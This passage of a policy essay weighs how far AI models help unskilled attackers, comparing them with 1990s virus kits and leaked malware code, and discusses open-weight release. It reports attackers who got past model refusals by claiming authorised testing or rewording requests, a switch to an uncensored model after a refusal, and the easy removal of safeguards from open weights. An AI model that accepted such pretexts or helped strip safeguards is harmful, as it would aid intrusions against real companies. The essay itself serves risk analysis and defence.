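| Virus Construction Set | 1991 | A short text | A simple virus that displayed the text after a number of infections, then deleted two start-up files |
| Virus Creation Laboratory (VCL) | 1992 | Menu choices | Viruses and Trojan horses (harmful programs that pose as useful ones), with source code |
| PS-MPC | 1992 | A settings file | Source code for a virus, more compact than the VCL's |
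| Instant Virus Production Kit (IVP) | 1992 | A settings file | A virus or Trojan horse, or with some settings a program that did not work |
| G2 | 1993 | A settings file | Source code for a virus that could partly vary its own appearance |
| VBS Worm Generator | In use by February 2001 | Menu choices | A worm that spread by e-mail or online chat |

Not all kits were free. A French programmer released one called GENVIR, whose menus worked until the user tried to generate the finished virus. The program then stopped and required a payment of 120 francs. Fuhs did not know whether anyone ever paid.

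Most of the viruses these kits produced worked. Fuhs called the VCL's output fully functional and stable, and said nearly the same of PS-MPC, which he thought was probably the most widely distributed kit. He reported viruses that didn't work only from the IVP. Someone who had chosen a kit because he could not program had little hope of finding out what was wrong with one.

Kit viruses mostly failed after they were made, when they had to spread to other people's computers. They shared large blocks of code, so any good scanner recognised them. The kits of 1992 also didn't help distribute the viruses, so users had to circulate infected disks or files themselves. Fuhs knew of one disgruntled employee who made several viruses with kits and infected the company's computers, but that person already had access to those computers.

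Few viruses of any kind spread in the wild. In Gordon's counts, the number of known viruses rose more than ninefold between 1993 and 1999, while the number in the wild only doubled. Neither total separates kit viruses from handmade ones, so we can't calculate a failure rate for kits from them. But anyone with a kit could add a virus to the known total in an afternoon, while a virus counted as in the wild only if it reached strangers' machines and kept spreading there.

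In terms of the formula, the kits raised c a great deal for one narrow crime, and s stayed very low.

### The Anna Kournikova worm

By far the most successful kit user was Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old in the Netherlands who called himself OnTheFly. In early 2001 he downloaded the VBS Worm Generator, written by a 17-year-old, reportedly from Argentina, who called himself Kalamar. De Wit said he made his worm in one minute. Ashworth, in *Anna Kournikova Worm*, worked through the same menus and thought it had probably taken up to five minutes.

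De Wit left most of the kit's settings unchanged, including the e-mail's subject line and text and the date in the following January when infected machines would open a website. He changed the website to that of a Dutch computer shop, where he had just bought equipment and whose page he happened to have open. He also named the attachment to look like a photograph of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. When Microsoft Outlook users opened it, the worm sent a copy to everyone in their address book. The recipients often knew the sender, which made them less suspicious.

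The first warnings about the worm went out on 12 February 2001. Fansler's *Virus Generators and Their Implications* cites a specialist at the mail-scanning company MessageLabs, who said it was spreading twice as fast as ILOVEYOU had the year before. The antivirus company McAfee found it in 50 large firms. According to Ashworth, another antivirus company still ranked it first among viruses in the wild at the end of the month.

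De Wit published a confession online and turned himself in. He wrote that he had used the kit "because I don't know any programming languages", and he insisted that Kalamar had nothing to do with the worm. He said he had wanted to give Kournikova some publicity and to prove that people had learned nothing from ILOVEYOU.

He was largely right on that last point. After ILOVEYOU, Microsoft had published an Outlook update that would also have stopped his worm. Many companies had not installed it because it was a large download and they were unsure that it worked. Up-to-date scanners may have helped more. Fansler made two new worms with the same kit, and a scanner with virus definitions from five days before the outbreak caught both. However, he did not test de Wit's own file, and Grazi wrote that the worm was a real threat for a few days while antivirus companies updated their products.

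De Wit did almost none of the technical work. He contributed the file name, which promised a photograph that strangers would want to see. The kit and Outlook together gave him a way to reach those strangers without anyone carrying a disk, which the kits of 1992 had not provided.

De Wit's virus did harm mostly by clogging mail systems. The kit also offered payloads that would crash infected machines. He left them off, but someone with worse intentions could have turned one on in the same five minutes. He was as unskilled as other kit users whose viruses failed to spread, so a defender who judged kits by their usual results would not have expected his outbreak.

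### What beginners on crime forums got from AI

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that AI models had helped today's beginners the way the kits helped de Wit. They searched their collection of cybercrime forum posts for threads that mentioned AI and kept the 97,895 begun between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 10 December 2025. They chose 3,203 of these to read closely: 300 at random, 300 spread across the topics that a statistical model had found, and about 2,600 that an open-weight model had flagged as being about AI-assisted coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

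People coding with AI were rare in the two samples other than the flagged threads. Those threads were long and detailed, and on their own they would have given the impression that the forums were full of such people.

Forum members were very interested in "Dark AI", chatbots that their sellers advertised as free of safeguards and specially trained for crime, and kept asking for free access. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used these products successfully to learn hacking or make working tools. In 2024, the apparent developers of one product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot. It ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model, and they said that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better.

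People who could already program were happier with AI, which they used to save time on routine code, much of it for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Several argued that it was useful only to people like them. One said that someone without a basic grasp of programming would not know which part of the code had broken, or even how to ask the chatbot to fix it. When one member posted a method for disguising malware with the help of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, another replied that the results would be so easy to analyze that an analyst could go home after an hour a day.

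Sellers and volunteers on the forums also supplied beginners with ready-made scripts, much as virus writers had once supplied kits. Beginners got more from these scripts than from asking a model for something new. Hughes and colleagues add that newcomers wanted company and a sense of belonging as much as knowledge, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for a community.

By late 2024, forum members in the study were finding that a jailbreak for a hosted model usually stopped working within days. They turned to sharing jailbreaks for models they could download and run themselves. Those jailbreaks keep working indefinitely, but Hughes and colleagues judged that the models were far less useful, ran more slowly and needed expensive hardware.

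Successful beginners may have kept quiet. Hughes and colleagues accept this possibility, but they argue that anyone with a repeatable method would have gained money and status by showing it off, as people on the same forums did with AI methods for spam and fraud. That argument is good for people who care about their standing on a forum, but weaker for a beginner whose model answers every question, since he has less reason to visit one. Forum members were already complaining about falling traffic and an ageing membership.

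The larger problem is that the data end six months before the release of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. According to The Decoder's account of AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February 2026, on short hacking tasks.

### Beginners who broke in with AI

Evidence from attackers' own computers is less reassuring. In early 2026 an intruder took over a server and used it to attack other organisations. The owner copied the intruder's working files before cleaning the machine and gave them to security researchers. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the files contained records of more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents and of break-ins at 14 or more companies. An agent is an AI model with software that lets it run commands, look at the results and decide what to try next. The attacker mostly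 used Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 4.5, and occasionally OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex.

The attacker described in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) rarely gave the AI agents precise instructions. A typical prompt was "recon this", after which the agent examined the target, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected the data. He told the agents that he was doing authorised security testing. They reported a policy violation only ten times in all his sessions, and when they did, he reworded the request. He also carelessly had Claude edit his CV, which included his full name, on the same server.

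The agents also estimated what the stolen data might be worth, but the logs contain no evidence that he earned anything from it. He had enough help to get in, but he may not have known what to do next.

In a second case, AI helped attackers reach many targets without much technical depth. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon says the attackers used at least two commercial AI providers, but doesn't name the models. They got in by trying common passwords on login pages that the owners had left open to the internet, not by exploiting a flaw in the firewalls. They relied on AI to write their scripts and plan what to do once inside. Amazon rated the attackers' own ability as low to medium.

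Their notes record repeated failures against better-protected targets. Some targets had installed their updates, and others had closed the connections the attack needed. The AI wrote technically accurate commands, but the attackers could not adapt when a network differed from the plan or fix an exploit that failed, so they moved on to easier victims. The man in the OALABS case apparently had no more skill, but he left such problems to the agent.

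Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published a wider collection in August 2026, drawn from AI logs that attackers had accidentally exposed. The clearest example of a beginner was a man who wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but did not understand the code he was getting. The model wrote the basic tool but then resisted further requests as suspicious, so he had to argue with it over every repair. Talos concluded that beginners got working but limited tools, while skilled attackers achieved far more, which agrees with what forum members had said. The logs came from programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, but Talos does not say which model this man used.

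Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that individuals used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus to attack many victims at once, in campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, which are not typical. Hughes and colleagues warn that security firms gain from presenting a small experiment as a major trend. The OALABS and Talos accounts also come from security firms, but both rely on records that the attackers never meant anyone to see.

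### Why the known cases involve hosted models

The attackers in almost all of these cases used hosted models, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) says the same of the Talos collection as a whole. This does not show that attackers avoid open-weight models. Anthropic can report misuse of Claude because it sees the requests, but no company sees requests made to a model on a private computer. Talos was looking for the files that cloud-based AI tools leave behind.

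Local use can still leave some evidence. The OALABS logs survived because they were on the server, and an agent running an open-weight model could leave similar files. Talos found a Spanish-speaking attacker whose first model refused to look for weaknesses in an app on the messaging service Telegram. He switched to an uncensored model, which Talos does not name, and it worked through his list of targets quickly. In at least one case, his agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users' details. But investigators find such files only when an attacker makes a mistake, so the known cases probably include too many careless people and too few who kept everything on their own machines.

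Attackers also had little reason to leave hosted models, which were more capable and seldom refused them for long. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues but did not test that the OALABS attacker could now easily do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. This is plausible because another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks. However, the US standards agency NIST found that even the newer open-weight Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a long simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

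### Trials with novices

Case reports cannot show how many beginners tried and failed, or what the successful ones would have managed without AI. Researchers can find out the second by running trials that give people the same kind of task with and without a model.

Meta ran an early study of whether its open-weight model, Llama 3 405B, helped people hack. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes the study, which had 62 Meta employees as participants. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half were technical staff without that expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with the search engine and the model. The researchers recorded how far people got and how long each phase took. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that neither group gained significantly from the model.

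Everyone used the model in the second challenge, so practice should have made it look more helpful than it was, but there was still no clear benefit. However, an hour is short, the second challenge may have been harder, and Meta was testing its own product. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but this is the only trial discussed here that used an open-weight model.

AISI commissioned a larger trial from the research institute RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned half of 157 people of differing skill to work with AI and half to work without it. The AI group had access to hosted models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up a complete attack. The trial ran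 from September 2025 to January 2026.

Most of the differences between participants with and without AI were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

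Chance alone can easily produce a gain of 18 points when groups are small. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 40 novices work without AI and 40 with it, and that 8 finish in the first group and 15 in the second. The difference is 17.5 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or more than 30 points. "Not significant" here means that the trial was too small to show whether AI made a difference, but people often misread it as showing that AI made none.

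In the trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the model gave people enough basic knowledge, or enough encouragement, to keep going. Many of the people in section 2's invented scene would have given up at this point. Safeguards got in the way somewhat. Half of the people with AI met a refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

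RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. The agents solved every challenge in less than an hour each, for under $20 in total. The human participants had been allowed eight hours. The researchers wrote prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process got stuck.

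In the retest, the researchers ran the agents themselves instead of giving them to novices, and they knew that each challenge had a solution. A real beginner might fail to install the software or give up too early, and a real target might have someone watching it. But the OALABS attacker had succeeded against real companies with an older model, which weakens these objections. The agent also carried out the steps itself in the retest, so a lack of skill could cause far fewer problems than in the first trial, where participants had to understand the model's advice and carry it out. Since GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on short tasks, an open-weight model could probably now do at least some of the same work.

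A hacking contest called NeuroGrid gave mixed evidence on whether AI helps hackers. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73% of the 120 with AI agents solved one or more, compared with 46% of the 958 without them, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. But Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that experienced teams benefited and weaker ones did worse with AI. In the RAND trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain most. NeuroGrid teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the weaker teams that chose it may have differed from those that did not. The RAND trial is therefore the better guide, even though its own estimate is very uncertain.

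### How a model differs from a kit

Every worm made with the VBS Worm Generator was a version of one program, which Grazi described as a single skeleton with plug-ins that the user could switch on. Someone who wanted a feature that wasn't on the menu had to learn programming or wait for Kalamar to add it. In the notes, Kalamar promised that a later version would infect more kinds of file and warned that two of the options would cancel each other out. The notes could not help a user whose worm had failed for a reason Kalamar had not foreseen.

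A user can ask a model about that failure. One man in the Talos collection knew a lot about bulk e-mail but little about software, and had AI build and run a large mailing system for him. When something broke, he often told the model to find out what was wrong. It did so, although many of the faults came from its own earlier changes. A feature that proves who sent a message stayed broken throughout. Such repairs are unreliable, but kit users had no comparable help.

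The ability to adapt to a target matters more. De Wit's worm did the same thing on every machine it reached. In an extortion case that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Code helped decide how to get into each network, which data to take and how to word the threats. A kit's author had to make all these decisions in advance, for victims he knew nothing about.

For this reason, c does not have a single value for AI models. It nearly did for a kit, because a kit brought almost everyone who used it up to the same level at one task. A model may enable a beginner to guess passwords on 600 firewalls but give the same beginner no help in breaking into a well-kept network. Any estimate of c has to be for a specific crime, target and model release date.

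A model's release date matters because users can now become more capable without improving their own skills. The script kiddies of the 1990s could become dangerous by learning. *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which studied six years of data from student hacking contests at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that this learning is now breaking down. In 2026 the median time to a first solution on a hard problem was five minutes, but the rate at which students improved differed by 43 percentage points between the groups before and after AI. The paper concludes that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. The data are observational, and the students may have changed in other ways too.

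If they are right, more beginners will stay beginners. That would have been good news when they relied on kits, because a user who learned nothing could never do more than the kit allowed. Today, a person can do more without learning anything by switching to a better model, and the improvement can be large. Almost nobody in the first RAND trial could finish the harder attack chains with the chatbots of August 2025, but by April 2026 an agent needed less than an hour for each challenge.

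## What happened after malware source code was published, and what happens to published weights

In the formula, P is the number of people with access to a tool. Virus kits circulated freely, but criminals who sold malware tried to keep its source code to themselves, because anyone who had the code could change the program and compete with them. Sometimes the code leaked anyway or its author gave it away. Three releases between 2011 and 2016 show what people did with the code.

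### Zeus, 2011

Zeus was a kit for making programs that stole money from online bank accounts. It normally sold for as much as $10,000, according to HITB's *Source code leaked for pricey ZeuS crimeware kit* (2011), so most amateurs couldn't afford it.

The ZeuS source code changed hands several times before it became public. In February 2011 Krebs on Security (2011), a blog about computer crime, reported that the author had given it to the maker of a rival kit called SpyEye, and that a third party now seemed to be offering it to the highest bidder. The Danish security firm CSIS saw the code for sale on at least two criminal forums in March, according to its statement in The Hacker News' *Complete ZeuS source code has been leaked* (2011). In early May CSIS found all of the code available for free on several forums and built a working copy in its laboratory. It is unclear who leaked it. Krebs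 on Security later reported a theory that the leak was a marketing ploy to create demand for add-ons.

Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (2011) predicted that malware writers would modify the code, and the first results appeared within about three months. Researchers found parts of Zeus inside Ramnit, a worm that had been spreading since January 2010 and made up 17.3% of the malicious software the security company Symantec detected in July 2011. The Zeus code let this already widespread worm alter a bank's web pages as the victim's browser displayed them, which defeated some of the checks banks used to identify customers.

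In late August, *Ice IX, the first crimeware based on the leaked ZeuS sources*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, described a new kit that cost $1,800, although buyers could have had the Zeus code for free. They were presumably paying for someone else to turn the code into a product and maintain it. Bodmer's *SpyEye Kicked to Curb*, which investigated how SpyEye's developers had neglected their customers, found that four criminal groups replaced SpyEye with Ice IX almost overnight in December. The people who copied Zeus therefore competed for customers at least as much as for victims.

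The Zeus leak gave everyone access to the source code, but far fewer people could build something with it. Those few kept developing it for years. ZLoader, a descendant of Zeus, was still getting new versions in 2024.

### Hidden Tear, 2015

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. In August 2015 Utku Sen, a Turkish security researcher, published a small working example called Hidden Tear on the code-sharing site GitHub. He presented it as teaching material and warned people not to use it as real ransomware.

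In November Sen explained that he had also weakened Hidden Tear on purpose. It generated its keys from a number that was easy to guess, so someone who knew this could recover a key by trying the possibilities. Sen expected beginners to copy the code without noticing the weakness, which would let their victims get their files back for free.

Beginners did use the code. By early February 2016 Kaspersky had found about two dozen programs based on Hidden Tear, many of them barely changed apart from the ransom note and the address that received the keys. Researchers used the flaw Sen had planted to write free decryption tools, which helped some victims. But Sen had by then revealed where the flaw was, and a copier who could program only had to replace the part that made the keys.

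Some people who copied the program broke it by accident. One version that appeared in January 2016 lost its encryption key. Even the attacker could not have restored the files, so the victim was worse off than after an attack by someone competent.

Sen had built a different trap into a second ransomware project, EDA2. He put a back door in the program that criminals would run on their server to collect keys, and planned to retrieve the keys through it. When criminals used EDA2 in January 2016, they ran the server on a free web host, which closed their account and deleted the keys before Sen could get in. The attackers then offered to release keys if Sen took Hidden Tear down. He did, but other people already had copies, and new variants kept appearing. There is little sign that the copiers competed for victims, since anyone who opens the wrong attachment can become one.

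### Mirai, 2016

Mirai infected webcams, video recorders, home routers and other small internet-connected devices. It joined them into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under common control, which its operators used for denial-of-service attacks. The original version got in by trying a list of 62 factory username and password combinations, which worked on devices whose owners had never changed them, so it did not need an exploit.

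*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis and colleagues, tracks the botnet from August 2016 to February 2017, partly through the probes it sent to 4.7 million monitored internet addresses. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. On 30 September, nine days after Mirai's attack on the Krebs on Security website peaked, one of its creators posted the source code on HackForums. US prosecutors later said he wanted deniability, because finding the code on his computer would prove less if many people had it.

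A few variants already existed by then, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, but many more followed. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 distinct samples. That figure overstates the variety, because an operator needs a separate file for each type of chip. The researchers also found 67 control-server addresses in the samples and sorted them into 33 groups, each with its own infrastructure, which is a better guide. The samples also contained 48 different password lists, and changing the list is about the easiest edit anyone could make.

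Over the following months, some copiers extended Mirai to 11 more protocols, the standard ways in which devices communicate. The most important change came eight weeks after the release, when one variant gained an exploit for home routers and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. Infections peaked then at about 600,000 and had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February.

People who copied Mirai's code competed for the same devices. After infecting a device, Mirai shut down the login service it had used to get in and killed rival malware, including other versions of Mirai. If ten operators divide 300,000 vulnerable devices equally, ten times as many people have a botnet, but together they can send no more traffic than one operator with all the devices could. They can attack ten targets at once, but each with only a tenth of the traffic. The router exploit mattered so much because it increased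 the number of devices that could be infected.

Crowding of this kind would limit some misuse of AI, because attackers who all look for the same badly protected firewalls interfere with each other or find that someone else has already broken in. It would limit fraud much less, because victims are plentiful and one fraudster rarely prevents another from finding them.

Mirai's code outlasted the original botnet. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) counted 13,281 pieces of malware for internet-connected devices in 2016 and 80,853 in 2018, and Mirai made up about half of the total in its biggest year. But counts of variants can overstate the number of people involved. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Fortinet concluded a single author was responsible for four variants with different names.

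### What copiers changed and what they left alone

Ransomware gangs later lost control of their own code. Someone posted the source code of Babuk on a Russian-language forum in September 2021, and by 2023 the security company SentinelOne had found ten ransomware families that used it to attack one common type of company server. In early 2022 a Ukrainian researcher released the code of the Conti gang, which had declared support for Russia's invasion, and a hacker group used it to attack Russian organisations. In September 2022 the kit for building LockBit 3.0 leaked, apparently through an angry developer. The following year Kaspersky examined almost 400 LockBit samples and found that the leaked kit had produced 312 of them, many still with its default settings.

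Nobody got the code back in any of these cases. A CSIS researcher made this point about Zeus within days, when the code was already in at least three places. Most people who copied a program barely changed it, so their versions were easy to recognise, and the number of copiers is a poor measure of the extra harm. That harm depended much more on the few who added something, such as Ramnit's developers or whoever gave Mirai the router exploit. A large rise in P may therefore matter mainly because it makes the code more likely to reach one of these people.

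### How uncensored models spread

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove most of its safeguards. People usually call the result an uncensored model, and many who make one share it on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing AI models.

The security firm 10a Labs searched that site for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Repackaging was far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. Most repackagers had not removed any safeguards themselves, and some took requests from the public.

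As with Mirai, most of this is shallow copying, but it still matters because it makes the models easy to install. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub built on uncensored models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, as one popular service let people install a model with a single command. This was before the supply of models jumped in November, when a new tool automated the removal of safeguards and the output of original uncensored models went from about 89 a month to about 338.

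10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that safeguards would block. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. An AI model sorted the applications and no human checked a sample, so the 25% is rough. It also counts published software, and nobody knows how much of that software hurt anyone. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or seven each on average. Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, so the low average suggests that most of the applications had few users.

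Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much higher number in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They started from 1,218 models known to be uncensored and traced others that people had derived from them or trained on the same data. This gave 11,598 uncensored models, and all 84 that they tested at random were uncensored. Twenty-five had more than a million downloads each. The most popular, with over 19 million, was an ordinary model that its developer had originally released without safeguards. Download counts include repeat downloads and downloads by automated systems, so they don't show how many people, or how many criminals, downloaded a model.

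Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for evidence of crime and found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly concerning erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were giving newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own substitutes for the "Dark AI" products that Hughes and colleagues found disappointing. The listings were few compared with the thousands of models available, which is consistent with forum members talking about AI more than they used it. However, the listings, like the forum posts, predate the strongest open-weight models.

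More recently, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The three totals use different definitions, so they don't form a trend.

These totals don't measure how many people have a model that is good at hacking. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, because models of that size run on laptops and home graphics cards. GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model for hacking when the US government tested it in September 2026, has 753 billion. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 375 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer. Almost anyone could run Mirai's code, but using GLM-5.3 in private requires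 buying or renting expensive machines. For now, this keeps P for the most dangerous models well below the number of people who could download them. The expense is not much of an obstacle to an organised gang, and it matters less as smaller models improve.

### What the websites that host models can do

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, break into them or produce malicious code. A model without safeguards does not obviously fall under that rule, since its maker may have wanted only a chatbot that never refuses. In early October 2026 the site removed one model whose maker had advertised it for offensive hacking. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same person still had other unrestricted models there, and other people were also offering models for offensive hacking. The company did not answer when he asked why it had removed that model and left the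 rest. Lin and colleagues wrote in a 2025 study that the site acted only when users reported a model.

Even a strict host could not undo the publication of a model. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other platforms. In 2025 the website Civitai banned AI models made to imitate real people, and its users organised to download them and re-upload them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they ended up on Hugging Face.

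Removal could still do some good. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a determined criminal could strip a model's safeguards himself, but that this is different from handing such models to everyone. The 10a Labs figures support him, because new applications followed ease of installation more closely than the number of models. Closing many booter services at once also reduced attacks for a while. Half of the repackaged copies came from three accounts, so a host that removed those accounts could make uncensored models noticeably less convenient for a while. One of the three has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says further copies survive elsewhere, but gives no count.

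The drawback is that the same accounts also serve people with harmless purposes. One of the three had converted more than 26,000 models, only a few of them uncensored. A sensible host would start with models whose makers openly advertise them for attacks. This would be a modest measure that Hugging Face's policy already allows.

### Delaying a release

A developer has more control over a model than a host does, but only until it publishes the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks, giving access only to selected security partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai admitted it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after releasing the weights.

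Two weeks is enough time for partners to find some flaws and programmers to write some fixes, but rarely enough for everyone else to install them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for such work. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model with similar abilities, and limited it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. This gave defenders a head start of months, rather than the two weeks that Z.ai's delay gave them.

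Z.ai also said it would use the two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. Whether or not it did, they remained weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, but their result is unsurprising because refusals also did little to hinder AISI's testers with other open-weight models.

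### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without documents that could help someone misuse biology, then trying to restore the knowledge by training them on such material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this added training on 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods, and their other abilities did not suffer.

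Sen built the protection into Hidden Tear before release, as filtering does, because he knew he would lose control once he published. But his trap was a single mistake in a short program, and a copier who understood it could fix it in minutes. Filtering does not depend on secrecy in this way, because someone who knows exactly what is missing still has to collect it and pay for the training.

Filtering also has weak points. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if the user supplied it in the prompt. An agent that can search the web might find much of that information itself. Since 300 million tokens is a tiny fraction of what developers use to train a model, a state or a rich company could train a filtered model on much more. Filtering would mainly stop people who lack the material or the money, and most amateurs lack both.

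Filtering training data also suits biology better than hacking. A model can be very useful even if it can't explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but it has to be able to recognize software flaws to program well. GLM-5.3 became more than twice as good at building exploits as its predecessor after training aimed at coding and at finding flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's developers had not intended so large an increase. Filtering out some documents would probably not have prevented it.

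### The marginal-risk argument

Open release also has advantages for defenders. In 2026 Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models. Safeguards on the American models it tried to use blocked its requests because they could not distinguish the investigation from an attack, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2. An investigator with a local model also doesn't have to send a victim's private files to another company. Published malware source code helped defenders too. Antonakakis and colleagues relied on Mirai's source code to work out how to measure Mirai and to distinguish its variants from other malware.

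*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, an influential 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, argued that misuse should be measured by marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines, hosted models and other existing tools. Under this approach, an analyst should describe the threat, assess how well existing defences handle it, and then show what the open model changes. The paper's review of the research at the time found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added for most kinds of misuse. That was a fair criticism of studies that showed a model giving dangerous advice but never checked whether a web search would turn up the same advice.

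The evidence has changed a good deal since then, but the test is still useful. The difficulty is choosing the baseline. If each new model is compared only with the previous one, every release can look harmless while the total harm grows. For example, if each of ten releases raises expected harm by 10%, expected harm ends up 2.6 times what it was. The baseline also matters when comparing open models with hosted ones. The comparison should use hosted models as misusers actually find them, with monitoring and account bans, which are weak restraints but have some effect.

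Özcan and colleagues object to waiting for proof of harm, because a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing it. They would let developers publish more capable models only as evidence of safety accumulates. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks restrictions would make people less safe, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before they release it. Saxe grants that attackers can remove the safeguards from open models, which makes those models more useful to them than closed ones. His argument therefore depends on defenders adopting the tools before attackers do. Many defenders are slow to act, as some companies were in installing the Outlook update before the Kournikova worm.

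*Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) calls open source safe, secure and good for growth, and describes it as a transparent way to share technology. Transparency is a strong argument for ordinary software, because outsiders can read the code and find mistakes, but they cannot read billions of weights in the same way.

By the autumn of 2026, the dispute was partly about what had already happened. Some weeks after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public sign of any change, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a rush of critical software flaws that people named "Black October". He largely stood by his view that open models speed up existing trouble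 rather than create a new kind, but he admitted to being nervous about it and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

Neither the month without visible harm nor the wave of flaws disclosed in October is strong evidence about whether open-weight models are being misused. Defenders searching their own code with AI would also produce a wave of newly disclosed flaws, and Lambert does not trace the October ones to open-weight models. The first significant products of the Zeus leak took about three months to appear, and Mirai's most damaging variant took eight weeks, so a month without visible harm is about what we would expect whether or not somebody was working on something worse.

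## How one amateur's program reached millions of machines

In the formula, s is the share of attempts that reach a victim. That definition suits someone who breaks into computers one at a time. The author of a self-copying program makes only one attempt, when he releases it, and the program then spreads without him. For him, s is better read as the number of victims per release. That number was close to zero for most viruses, but Halstead and Righetti list about 50 million infected machines for ILOVEYOU, released in 2000.

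### The threshold between dying out and spreading

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two researchers at IBM, worked out in the early 1990s why the results differed so much. Xu, Lu and Xu (2012), in *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks*, credit them with starting the study of how computer viruses spread, by adapting models of infectious disease. Their simplest model has two rates:

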